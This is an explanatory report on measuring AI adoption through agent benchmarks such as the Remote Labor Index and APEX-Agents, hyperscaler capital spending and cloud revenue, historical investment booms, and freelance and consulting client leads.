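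At those budgets, an agent's score can rise without the agent yet being worth hiring. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 on each project, it would need to succeed 24% of the time to break even at the average project price of $633, and 75% of the time at $200, excluding the cost of checking its work. Opus 4.8, with its $50 budget, would need 8% and 25%, so its score of 8.3% roughly breaks even at the average price if checking is free. Most projects should use less than the full budget, which would lower these thresholds.

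The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human decisions on four earlier models, then applied it to two newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. The judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

A bathroom redesign submitted by GPT-5.5 shows how such errors arise. GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and malformed. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and today's agents are weak at operating 3D software. Rising scores from an automated judge may therefore partly reflect work that looks better but is still flawed.

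Success on these projects doesn't fall with length either. The Center for AI Safety found that it stayed flat or rose slightly, and decided not to calculate time horizons. Agents can finish some digital art or code in minutes that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly. The evidence on slope is weaker than in the MIT survey, since even Fable 5 succeeded on only about 38 projects. But it makes short written answers a less likely explanation for the flat slope in that survey.

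### GDPval and other professional assignments

GDPval, an OpenAI test, compares models' work with that of professionals in 44 US occupations. Industry experts grade the work. OpenAI also built an automated grader, but it agreed with experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. According to Mazeika and colleagues, when GDPval appeared in 2025, models were already near human parity on some kinds of task common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration.

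OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This gain is hard to interpret without the actual scores. Six points could take an agent from 15% to 21%, past the threshold for checked work in the earlier example, or from 60% to 66%, which would cross neither threshold. Results on v2 also can't be compared with results on the original test.

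Another test, APEX-Agents, does publish levels. Its tasks take several hours and cover investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. On the leaderboard in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 scores 75.5%, with an error margin of 4.7 points. Fable 5.1, the successor to the model that completed 15.8% of the freelance projects, scores 68.6%.

Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed the Remote Labor Index, GDPval and APEX-Agents. They expect AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but argue that even a high score would not mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, leaves out tutoring, project management and anything else that requires talking to the client or working in a team. Its briefs come from the freelancers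 who did the work, so they contain enough information to finish it.

### Why the measures disagree

Much of the gap between 15.8% and more than 70% comes from the kind of work an agent must deliver. Language models work best with text. A freelance project may require an animation that matches a voice-over, or views of a house that are consistent from every angle, and agents often can't detect their own mistakes in this work.

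The standards also differ, since an answer in the MIT survey only has to meet the minimum requirements, while a submission in the Remote Labor Index has to match work that a professional completed successfully. The index therefore leaves out freelancers who miss deadlines or disappoint clients. Real clients might also accept worse work at a tenth of the price. For both reasons, the index could understate how much freelance work AI can win, even if its evaluators are right about quality.

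The tests also show different rates of progress, with the fastest on the hardest test. In the MIT survey, the log odds of success rose by about 0.36 a year. On the Remote Labor Index, they rose by about two in nine months, or roughly 2.7 a year. At that pace, the best automation rate would rise from 10% to 90% in about 20 months, while the success rate on a task in the MIT survey would take 12 years to rise as much.

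The faster estimate is a poor forecast because it relies on two scores and a changed set-up, but it is useful as a test. Starting from 15.8% in July 2026, the faster pace implies an automation rate of about 73% in July 2027, and the slower pace implies about 21%. A result near either figure, with the set-up and budgets unchanged, would be much stronger evidence of the pace than another record on a mathematics benchmark.

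### Which measure to follow

| Kind of work | Measure to follow | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| Software that automated tests can check | METR's 80% horizon | Clean tasks hide how much help agents need |
| Short written work that someone reads before use | Share of answers rated usable without edits by Mertens and colleagues | No models released after August 2025 |
| Design, video, audio and 3D projects | Automation rate on the Remote Labor Index | Changing set-up and few recent models |
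| Documents and analysis in finance, law and consulting | APEX-Agents, with GDPval for a wider range of occupations | Self-contained tasks |
| Work that depends on clients or colleagues | A trial on the firm's own past jobs | Small samples |

For work that nobody will check, whether an agent succeeds on every attempt is more informative than its average success rate. AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, comes close to measuring this. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the test's questions correctly on all five attempts. Its average success rate must lie between 62.5%, if it always fails the other questions, and 91%, if every question is equally hard. Even 91% is too low for unchecked work where a mistake costs $10,000.

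A firm that runs its own trial should give the agent the client's original request, including anything unclear in it, and have someone who doesn't know who did the work decide whether to accept it. The firm should record the cost of the run, the time spent checking, and each time a person had to step in. Suppose, for example, that the reviewer accepts 20 of 50 jobs. The success rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 54%. This would show that the agent is worth its cost if the break-even rate is 20%, but would be inconclusive if the break-even rate is 35%.

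## Reading hyperscaler capital spending

In the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent $207 billion on long-lived assets, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Times figures cited by Finance.ua. They may spend as much as $740 billion for the full year. These sums are useful evidence about the speed of AI adoption only if a reader knows what they include and why the companies are spending.

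### Why spending is a signal

Hyperscalers lose money if they overbuild, and their contracts commit them to spending years further ahead. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* that Alphabet had $924.4 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September. It had also signed $130.5 billion of data-centre and energy leases that had not yet started, and guaranteed $98.5 billion of other companies' obligations. The purchase commitments equal more than four years of capital spending at this year's rate, though they run past 2031 and include electricity and video rights.

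Hyperscalers also act on private data about how much customers use AI. The Israeli news site Ynet reports that Google's models now process almost 32 billion tokens a minute, four times as many as a year ago. Companies choose whether to publish usage figures, but they have to report capital spending.

Spending also limits how much AI anyone can run later. Servers can be used soon after delivery, while a new building may take one to three years. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the four companies' spending, reports that about 65% of Alphabet's investment in technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which usually last six years. The rest went on data centres, which last seven to 40 years.

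Because equipment lasts for years, capacity depends on all of a company's recent purchases. In an invented example, a company buys $10 billion of servers in the first year, $18 billion in the second and $32 billion in the third. If it buys another $32 billion in the fourth, spending growth drops to zero, but its stock of servers still grows by 53%. Even if it halves its spending to $16 billion, the stock grows by 27%. A fall in spending can therefore be an early warning about AI use, even though it may not reduce that use for some time.

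### Compiling the figure

US-listed companies publish results within about a month of the end of a quarter, then file a report called a 10-Q. Capital spending appears in the cash-flow statement as purchases of property and equipment. Some statements cover the year so far, so a reader has to subtract to find a single quarter. Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for June, for example, gives cash flows for six months. Alphabet had spent $80.6 billion by the end of June and $132 billion by the end of September, so it spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter.

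Amazon's releases give totals for the past 12 months, so readers have to calculate its quarterly spending. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus purchases of property and equipment. In the 12 months to September, Amazon (2026) had operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of −$42.4 billion, so its purchases were $210.7 billion after subtracting asset sales and incentives. In the 12 months to June, the figures were $161.4 billion and −$7.6 billion, which gives purchases of $169 billion. The difference of $41.7 billion is how much more Amazon spent in the third quarter of 2026 than in the third quarter of 2025, which has dropped out of the total. CRN's *Amazon Q3 Results* (2025) puts spending in that earlier quarter at $34.2 billion. Amazon therefore spent $75.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which matches the Financial Times figure of $75.8 billion apart from rounding.

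Other published figures for the same quarter are slightly higher. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Just Reported $42B in Negative Free Cash Flow* (2026) gives $77.3 billion, probably before subtracting sales and incentives. Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion because he includes finance leases, which accountants treat much like purchases. This raises his total for the four companies to $210 billion. Microsoft's headline figure already includes finance leases, so the $207 billion total mixes two definitions. This has little effect on year-to-year comparisons if the mixture stays the same.

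The table is in billions of dollars. For 2025, the figures for Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft are worked back from published growth rates.

| Company | Third quarter 2025 | Third quarter 2026 | Growth | Free cash flow, third quarter 2026 | Company forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 34.2 | 75.8 | 122% | −33.5 | About 220 |
| Alphabet | 24.0 | 51.4 | 114% | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | About 35 | 45.2 | 30% | 18.6 | About 170 |
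| Meta | 19.4 | 34.9 | 80% | −2.1 | 135–145 |
| Total | 113 | 207 | 83% | About −26 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's financial year starts in July, so the September quarter is its first. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) notes that Microsoft's forecast of about $170 billion is for the calendar year. It can therefore be added to the other companies' forecasts, unlike a forecast for Microsoft's financial year.

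Company forecasts, or guidance, change faster than annual totals. In January, the four companies' guidance totaled at least $640 billion. By late April it had risen to as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard (2026), and by July to $745 billion. In October it fell to $740 billion.

A single quarter's growth can mislead. Amazon spent about $20 billion more than analysts had expected, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026). Without that extra spending, the four companies' spending would have grown by about 66% instead of 83%. Amazon kept its forecast for the year, which implies that its spending will fall to around $45 billion in the fourth quarter. Alphabet, by contrast, would have to spend $63–73 billion to meet its forecast.

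A two-year comparison is steadier. Fitzgerald's figures imply that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. If they spend $730 billion in 2026, their spending will have grown by an average of 71% a year, doubling every 15 or 16 months.

### Who pays for it

The companies used to pay for this investment easily with cash from their own operations. By Fitzgerald's count, their combined free cash flow over the past 12 months was $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter only Microsoft had positive free cash flow, and Meta's was negative for the first time since it went public in 2012.

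A company can have negative free cash flow and still make a profit. Amazon made a net profit of $20.7 billion in the quarter, and it had also had negative free cash flow for a time in 2022. But profits can overstate a company's ability to invest. Amazon's second-quarter profit of $62.6 billion included $53.4 billion of pre-tax income, mainly from its investments in Anthropic, and a rise in the value of a stake doesn't provide cash for servers unless Amazon sells the stake.

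Companies that spend more than their operations generate must use up savings, borrow or sell shares. In the third quarter, Alphabet issued $28.7 billion of debt and raised $12.4 billion from new shares, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). The same article reports that analysts expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027. LaC News24 (2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026.

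The credit-rating firm Moody's estimated in July that the same five companies and CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, had about $460 billion of direct debt. The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending* (2026) reports that Moody's considers the four largest companies' balance sheets very strong. Oracle is financially weaker, and a rival agency has cut Oracle's rating to one notch above junk.

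### Forecasts for 2027

Alphabet and Amazon both say they will spend considerably more in 2027. Forecasts often cover different sets of companies, so comparing them can give a false impression of growth.

| Amount | Year | Companies included |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $740 billion | 2026 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
| Up to $828 billion | 2026 | The same four and SpaceX |
| About $1 trillion | 2027 | Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft |
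| Up to $1,163 billion | 2027 | "Hyperscalers", in a Bank of America estimate |
| $278 billion | 2027 | SpaceX alone |

The $828 billion total in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes SpaceX because it now owns xAI, the developer of the Grok models. For the original four companies, spending $1 trillion in 2027 would be 35% above the top of this year's range. If SpaceX is included in both years and carries out its plan, the increase would be 54%.

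Spending $1 trillion would be a 35% increase on this year's $740 billion, about half the average growth rate since 2024. Bank of America's higher estimate would be a 57% increase, which is also below that average, or less if the bank includes more than four companies. The bank also expects free cash flow of about −$163 billion, which means that operations would generate roughly $1 trillion. To keep doubling their spending every 15 or 16 months after that, the companies would need either much faster revenue growth or lenders and shareholders willing to cover a widening gap.

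### Adjusting the headline

Capital spending misses much of the capacity that companies rent. Meta has a 20% stake in data-centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that are expected to cost $41 billion, and will lease the finished buildings from 2028 and 2029. At most $8.2 billion of that cost would appear in Meta's capital spending. S&P Global (2026) reports that Alphabet is also renting expensive cloud capacity from other companies because it is short of its own, and such rent counts as an operating cost. Someone compiling a total can add the value of leases that begin in each quarter, except where the total already includes the landlord's spending on the same building.

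The headline figure also includes assets that have little to do with AI. Amazon's $220 billion covers robots and satellites as well as data centres (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), accounted for $51.1 billion, or 65%, of the $78.7 billion that Fitzgerald counts for the third quarter, and some of the AWS spending paid for ordinary computing. One rough correction is to extend the trend from before 2023 and treat any spending above it as AI-related, as Soto and colleagues describe for national data on computer investment. They warn that this becomes less reliable over time, because other changes also move spending away from the old trend.

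Rising prices can make spending grow without adding as much capacity. Meta raised its forecast in April partly because components had become more expensive. If spending grows by a share g and prices by a share π, the volume of equipment grows by

(1 + g) / (1 + π) − 1

For example, if spending rises 80% and prices rise 25%, the volume of equipment bought rises 44%, since 1.80/1.25 is 1.44. The adjustment would be smaller if only memory chips became more expensive. If they made up 20% of the equipment budget and doubled in price, the same equipment would cost 20% more. Volume also doesn't measure computing power, because newer chips usually do more work per dollar.

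These adjustments can offset one another. Suppose a company's reported spending rises from $100 billion to $180 billion, including $20 billion of non-AI assets each year, while the value of newly leased AI capacity rises from $10 billion to $40 billion. Excluding the non-AI assets and adding the leases, its AI total rises from $90 billion to $200 billion, or 122%. If prices rise 25%, the volume rises 78%, close to the 80% growth in reported spending.

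### Why spending rises

Strong customer demand is the explanation most relevant to adoption. If it is right, cloud revenue should grow faster and new capacity should fill quickly. D'Innocenzio quotes Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying customers are "gobbling it up". Jassy also says that inference, the running of finished models, already brings in well over half of AWS's AI revenue. Inference is better evidence of current use than training, though a customer running inference may still be experimenting.

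Companies also build capacity to develop and run their own models. Alphabet's central costs, mainly AI research and development, led to an operating loss of $7.66 billion in the third quarter, according to The Business Times' *Alphabet shares fall after revenue miss, cash burn worsens* (2026). Meta did not sell cloud computing when it raised its forecast in April, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that it did not have a very precise plan for how each AI product would grow. Meta's spending therefore reflects its own expectations for AI and is only weak evidence of customer demand.

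Fear of falling behind can raise spending even if expected demand stays the same. Suppose a company thinks there is a 60% chance that it will need 100 units of capacity, a 25% chance that it will need 200, and a 15% chance that it will need 400. Write u for what it loses on each unit of demand it cannot serve, and o for what it loses on each idle unit. It keeps its expected loss lowest by building until the chance that demand will fit within its capacity is at least

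u / (u + o)

If the two losses are equal, this threshold is 50%, and the company builds 100 units. If unmet demand costs four times as much as idle capacity, the threshold is 80%, and it builds 200. At nine times, it builds 400. The company has quadrupled its plans without becoming more optimistic. Large budgets may therefore show only that companies take the possibility of an AI boom seriously, not that they think one is likely.

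### Why spending falls

| Cause of a fall | What else should happen |
|---|---|
| Weak demand | Cloud revenue slows, new contracts dry up and rented computing gets cheaper |
| Costly finance | Companies with negative free cash flow cut first, even though they still have plenty of orders |
| Shortages of power, chips or buildings | Companies report late deliveries, unfilled orders grow and rented computing gets more expensive |
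| Cheaper components | Companies spend less but install as much equipment as before |
| A deliberate slowdown in AI development | Companies or governments announce limits, and spending on training falls first |

Microsoft's latest figures suggest a shortage of capacity, though its capital spending alone could have been mistaken for a sign of weak demand. It spent $45.2 billion, less than the $50.7 billion analysts had expected, and cut its forecast for the year by $5 billion. It blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. Revenue at Azure, its cloud business, grew 48%, and Microsoft's finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply.

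The cost of finance may matter more in 2027. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% the day after it published its results. On 30 October, companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in market value, partly because of worries about AI spending and partly because of a poor forecast from chipmaker Intel. If investors keep reacting like this, hyperscalers may cut capital spending while customers are still waiting for capacity.

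National data can help identify a shortage. If capital spending keeps rising while data-centre construction levels off, Soto and colleagues suggest that supply constraints are one possible cause. Another is that companies have moved from constructing buildings to spending on software and running costs.

### Checking spending against revenue

If customers are filling the new data centres, cloud revenue should grow quickly too.

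| Cloud business | Revenue, third quarter 2026 | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | $46.0 billion | 39% |
| Azure | $33.2 billion | 48% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7 billion | 103% |
| Total | $109.9 billion | 56% |

Growth at AWS rose from 28% in the first quarter to 39% in the third. But the three companies' capital spending grew by about 85%, considerably faster than their combined cloud revenue. Google Cloud's figure also includes sales of computer systems built around Google's own AI chips. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that these sales contributed meaningfully to growth. Customers buy such a system once but pay for cloud services for as long as they use them.

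Revenue normally lags spending, so it helps to compare revenue growth with the previous year's spending. Amazon spent $115.9 billion in the 12 months to September 2025. Over the next 12 months, AWS's annualized revenue rose by about $52 billion, or 45 cents for each dollar spent the year before. Amazon has since spent $210.7 billion and expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in 2027. Growth of exactly 40% from the current annualized revenue of $184 billion would add $74 billion, or 35 cents per dollar. To reach 45 cents again, AWS would need to grow by about 51%.

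This ratio is crude because Amazon's spending includes warehouses and unfinished buildings. It may fall just because more of the money has gone into projects that will open later. But if it keeps falling after those projects open, customers are probably filling the capacity more slowly than Amazon built it.

Cloud revenue may be growing fast enough to cover this spending. If the four companies split their $740 billion between equipment and buildings as Alphabet does, and buildings last 20 years on average, this year's spending adds about $93 billion to annual depreciation. Over the past year, the three cloud businesses added $157 billion to their annual revenue. Another rise of that size would cover the depreciation, but it would also have to cover electricity, staff and interest.

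Contracted backlog, which is work that customers have ordered but companies have not yet recorded as revenue, extends further into the future. Alphabet's is $567.7 billion, or about 4.6 years of Google Cloud revenue at the current rate. In April, Google Cloud's backlog was just over $460 billion, nearly double what it was a quarter earlier. Such jumps usually come from a few huge contracts. Alphabet's backlog includes $16.8 billion from Crux AI, a joint venture in which Google owns a minority stake.

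A backlog turns into revenue only if the customers can pay. Hargreaves Lansdown, an investment platform, says that Amazon's backlog came from a wide mix of customers rather than a handful of AI companies. The mix matters because AI companies can pay for computing with investors' money, including money from the hyperscalers themselves.

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic helps show whether customers are buying the final product. Reports often give it as a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, not revenue earned over 12 months. Adding it to cloud revenue would count some money twice, because AI companies pay much of their income to cloud providers.

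These sources differ in reliability. Auditors check annual accounts, but the hyperscalers' quarterly figures in this comparison are unaudited. Companies still face legal penalties for false statements in quarterly filings. A run rate that the press attributes to unnamed sources is also unaudited, and outsiders cannot trace it to a filing.

### Two earlier investment booms

Britain's railway boom shows how far spending can run ahead of use. Companies spent about £6 million building railways in 1844 and about £44 million in 1847, when railways absorbed around 7% of national income. By comparison, the hyperscalers' $740 billion is a little over 2% of US GDP, and they spend some of it abroad.

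Railway share prices peaked in 1845, but spending kept rising until 1847 because companies already had Parliament's permission to build, and investors who had paid only part of the price of their shares still owed the rest. By the early 1850s, annual spending had fallen by about three-quarters. Hyperscalers' long contracts could similarly keep their spending rising for a while after they become less optimistic.

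Passengers made about 25 million railway journeys in 1844, 67 million in 1850 and 154 million in 1860. During the boom, spending doubled about once a year, while journeys took about four years to double. Journeys per mile fell slightly between 1844 and 1850, as the network grew from roughly 2,000 miles to 6,000, but by 1860 they were about 40% above their 1844 level. This growth came too slowly for many of the investors who had paid for the new lines.

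US telecom companies made a larger mistake about demand in the late 1990s. WorldCom, a leading operator, spread the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Two AT&T researchers, Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, estimated at the time that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second.

Telecom companies' capital spending peaked at roughly $120 billion in 2000 and had fallen by about half by 2003. Estimates from the period suggest that no more than 5% of the installed optical fibre was in use. With traffic doubling every year, it would have taken more than four years to fill the fibre, and better equipment prolonged the glut by letting each fibre carry more. Home broadband spread from a few per cent of American adults in 2000 to about half in 2007. Adoption was gradual during the investment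 boom and continued after the collapse.

Today's boom is more encouraging than the telecom one because hyperscalers report shortages rather than idle capacity. But servers last about six years, whereas fibre and railway lines last for decades. A server that sits idle for four years has lost most of its useful life, so if hyperscalers have overestimated demand, it will have less time to catch up than it did with the railways.

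### Which patterns would favour each view

Gradual change is more likely if spending growth slows while chips, power and finance are plentiful, and if revenue per dollar invested keeps falling even after new data centres open. Falling prices for rented computing would also suggest gradual change, unless they fell because new chips were much cheaper to run.

Abrupt change becomes more likely if spending, adjusted for prices, keeps doubling every 15 months or faster, cloud revenue catches up with it, and more of that revenue comes from ordinary businesses that pay out of their own earnings. If spending grows on borrowed money while revenue lags, that would look more like the railway and telecom booms, and would be weak evidence of how fast people will adopt AI.

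The level of spending hardly favours either view, because both can explain it. People who expect gradual change can point to railways, which took a larger share of national income and still spread over decades. People who expect abrupt change would also predict huge budgets. If, for illustration, spending of more than $700 billion in 2026 had a probability of 80% on the gradual view and 90% on the abrupt one, the likelihood ratio would be only about 1.1.

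AI adoption could be abrupt even if capital spending stopped rising. Meta expects to make its Muse model more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. If other companies managed the same, the servers already installed could do ten times as much AI work, a far larger increase than another year of 71% growth in spending would bring.

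## Counting client leads

Client leads come from people who buy work, whereas hyperscalers' spending reflects what sellers of computing expect. A fall in enquiries to a translation agency suggests substitution, with clients using AI instead, while a rise in enquiries to a firm that sets up AI agents suggests adoption. A firm that sells both services has to count their leads separately, because its total could stay at 20 a month while ten requests for translation are replaced by ten for help with agents.

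Some enquiries belong in neither group. Clients of the freelance marketplace Upwork hire people to turn AI-generated code into working websites or to improve machine translations, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*. Such a request shows that the client uses AI and that AI did not finish the job.

There appears to be no standard public series of client leads. Sellers rarely publish how many enquiries they receive, so most of the evidence is private or anecdotal. The public substitutes measure a slightly later stage, such as contracts signed, money spent or the previous year's purchases that buyers report in surveys.

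### Why leads can fall before revenue

Companies can let a freelancer's contract run out and not post another one. *AI's first substitution*, from Ramp, which manages business spending and can see what its customers pay for, points out that this requires no severance or HR process. Meanwhile, the freelancer still earns money from existing contracts.

A hypothetical consultancy signs four projects a month, and each lasts six months, so it has 24 running. Clients take two months to go from enquiry to signature. If leads halve at the start of January and the win rate stays the same, signings halve from March. The consultancy still has 24 projects at the end of February and 20 at the end of April. It doesn't get down to 12 until the end of August, eight months after the leads fell.

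Jobs usually adjust more slowly than freelance contracts because employment contracts are rigid and a job combines many tasks, some of which AI cannot do. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* explains that Hui, Reshef and Zhou studied freelancers partly for this reason.

### Freelance contracts after ChatGPT

The three researchers compared Upwork freelancers in occupations exposed to AI, such as copyediting, with freelancers in less exposed ones, such as data entry and video editing. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, exposed freelancers got about 2% fewer new contracts a month and earned about 5% less, relative to the others. The image generators released in early 2022 affected a different set of freelancers to the same degree. Within an occupation, freelancers with the best records lost the most, perhaps because AI helped weaker competitors produce similar work.

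These results cover only the first six to eight months after each release, when the models were much weaker than today's, and the losses were still growing when the data ended. A single seller could easily have missed the decline, since a freelancer who won 20 contracts a month would have lost only about one every ten weeks. Earnings fell more than contracts did, so a count of contracts alone would have missed over half of the drop in earnings.

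Other researchers have found much larger effects. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) cites a study in which demand for writing, translation and similar skills fell by 20–50%, while demand for skills such as chatbot development held steady or rose. The study's narrower categories may explain part of the difference, since an average over all exposed freelancers hides the larger declines in the worst-hit skills.

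### What businesses bought instead

Stevens, who works at Ramp, followed businesses' card payments and bills from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025. From the thousands of companies in Ramp's data, he kept those that spent at least $2,500 a month in 2021 and paid an online labour marketplace, such as Upwork or Fiverr, in each of the first two quarters of 2022. He counted only payments to OpenAI and Anthropic as AI spending because he could not reliably identify AI purchases from Google, Meta or Microsoft.

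The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66% at the end of 2021 to 0.14% in the third quarter of 2025, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85%. More than half of the businesses that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid nothing three years later.

But Stevens selected firms that were buying freelance work in early 2022, and some of them would have stopped anyway when their projects ended. The sample excludes newer marketplace customers, so it could lose buyers even in a stable market. These firms' total marketplace spending also did not start shrinking until 2024, so the earlier fall in its share came from growth in their other costs.

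To get closer to cause and effect, Stevens compared firms that had relied heavily on marketplaces with firms that had used them only a little. The heaviest users spent about $0.03 more on AI for each dollar they cut from marketplace spending. The next group spent $0.30 more, though this was statistically significant only in the last quarter. The heaviest users' marketplace spending was already unusually high at the end of 2021, which weakens the comparison.

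The $0.03 probably understates what it costs to replace a freelancer. The calculation measures both amounts against the lightest users, so it leaves out AI spending that every firm added, even if some of it pays for work that freelancers used to do. It also omits the wages of staff who now do the work with AI's help, which matter because even the best agent listed on the Remote Labor Index failed at most of its freelance projects.

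Marketplaces are also only part of freelance work. A reader of Ramp Economics Lab's *AI's First Substitution* objected that marketplaces represent the bottom of the market, and said that most companies the reader knew had hired more contractors in the past two years, usually for ongoing work. This is anecdotal, but Stevens's data can't disprove it, because a firm that meets a freelancer on Upwork and later pays them directly appears in the data as having stopped hiring.

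### Upwork's figures for 2026

Upwork's results are the most useful recent public data on one marketplace.

| | Third quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of work bought | About $1.0 billion (estimate) | $966 million | $914 million |
| Active clients | 794,000 | 763,000 | About 720,000 (estimate) |
| Spending per active client | $5,036 | $5,230 | $5,418 |
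| Upwork's revenue | $202 million | $192 million | $186 million |

The first column comes from Upwork (2025), the second from PYMNTS and the third from Upwork (2026). Multiplying clients by spending per client gives about $4 billion for the earliest column, or roughly four quarters of work, so spending per client must cover a year. This allows an estimate of the two missing figures. On these estimates, there were 4% fewer clients in the second quarter than a year earlier, and about 9% fewer in the third.

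A client who bought something last winter and nothing since may still count as active, so the number of active clients probably falls slowly when buyers leave. The remaining clients buy more. The average hourly contract reached a record 100 hours in the second quarter, and spending per contract rose 9% in the third.

Upwork had identified about 10% of its volume as more exposed to automation, and its chief executive said in August that this part was shrinking faster than expected. Even if it halved within a year and the rest stayed the same, total volume would fall by only about 5%.

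By contrast, work done by what Upwork calls AI-skilled talent grew 55% in a year, to $112 million in the third quarter. At that rate it doubles every 19 months. On a logistic curve, this corresponds to an r of about 0.44 a year and a rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in ten years. If total volume a year earlier was about $1 billion, work by all other freelancers fell by about 14% and would take nearly five years to halve. Both rates are closer to gradual than abrupt change.

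Relabelling could explain some of that shift, since a designer who adds AI skills to a profile may move into the growing category while doing the same work for the same clients. In the second quarter, Upwork instead reported "AI-related work", which grew only 22%. The two labels may cover different work, so the rise from 22% to 55% is not evidence of acceleration. Job posts are also a poor guide to AI use. Nearly half of freelancers in an Upwork survey had used AI on their latest project, according to PYMNTS, but only 16% of posts mentioned it.

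### Surveys of consulting clients

Source Global Research, which sells research to consulting firms, has surveyed consulting clients about AI since the first wave of interest in ChatGPT. In 2023, 60% said they were very likely to seek outside advice about AI. The company's *Understanding the market for AI-related consulting services* reports that this enthusiasm often led to only a few projects, or to short or even unpaid ones. A consulting firm that counted early enquiries as future revenue would have hired too many people.

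Source later asked what clients had actually done. In the second quarter of 2025, 81% had paid for AI advice in the previous 12 months, and by the first quarter of 2026 the share was 88%. The rise from 60% to 81% doesn't measure growth, because the question changed. The rise from 81% to 88% is more meaningful but small. The surveys behind Source Global Research's *The US Consulting Market in 2026* and Jotischky's (2026) *The UK Consulting Market in 2026* each had only 200 respondents. If the surveys of AI advice were the same size, a seven-point rise would be barely distinguishable from sampling error.

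The respondents all buy consulting, so 88% is not the share of all businesses that seek help with AI. That figure also can't rise much further, so project size is now more informative. Source Global Research found that in 2025, 66% of clients had bought small-scale help to test the technology and 54% had bought limited projects for a specific problem. In the latest survey, the share undertaking large, complex projects that might transform the business had tripled. The share receiving free work had also doubled, but free work shows what consulting firms hope to sell later rather than what clients will pay for.

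Britain's Management Consultancies Association also polled more than 350 client leaders and found that two in five organisations were looking to consultants for help with digital and technological change, according to Consultancy.uk's *UK consulting clients turning to sector for AI transformation support* (2026). That category includes plenty of work unrelated to AI.

### A consulting pipeline that nearly stopped

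In *The Tech Consulting Market Isn’t Looking Good* (February 2026), the database consultant Brent Ozar wrote that his pipeline of new work had "almost shut off" in December. About half of the tech consultants who replied to his LinkedIn poll were finding it harder than before to bring in clients. Managers at several of his existing clients had told him that in 2026 they would try AI first whenever they wanted to buy, build or hire.

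That last detail makes substitution plausible, but people who discussed the poll also blamed general uncertainty and the US economy. Ozar had long planned to be mostly on holiday from December to February, so the drought had not yet hurt him. The holiday also makes the drought harder to interpret, since potential clients who knew he was away might not have enquired. He did not publish how many leads he normally gets at that time of year.

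Ozar's poll had only three possible answers and mostly reached data specialists and developers. He pointed out that some self-described consultants work full time for one client for months or years, and might not notice a weaker market until they next looked for work. He also recalled that in March 2020 he expected up to a year without work, but tech consultants became busier than ever. His account is a good reason to start counting client leads, but it is weak evidence about the speed of AI adoption.

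### Keeping a useful count

A seller could settle more of these questions with a simple spreadsheet:

1. Write down the tests for a qualified lead, such as a minimum budget and a start date within six months, and keep them fixed. Count each client once per project, on the date of first contact.
2. Record the service requested, with separate categories for work that AI could do, help with adopting AI, and repairs to work that AI started.
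3. Record the channel, such as search, referral, a marketplace or a past client.
4. Keep a comparison service that sells to similar clients but has little exposure to AI. An agency that writes advertisements might use its event-management leads.
5. When a lead goes nowhere, ask why, and distinguish "we used AI" from "we hired someone else", "we postponed it" and "we never heard back".
6. Track the win rate and the value of each signed project.

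If L is the number of qualified leads, w the share that the seller wins and v the average value of a project, the value of new work is

V = L × w × v

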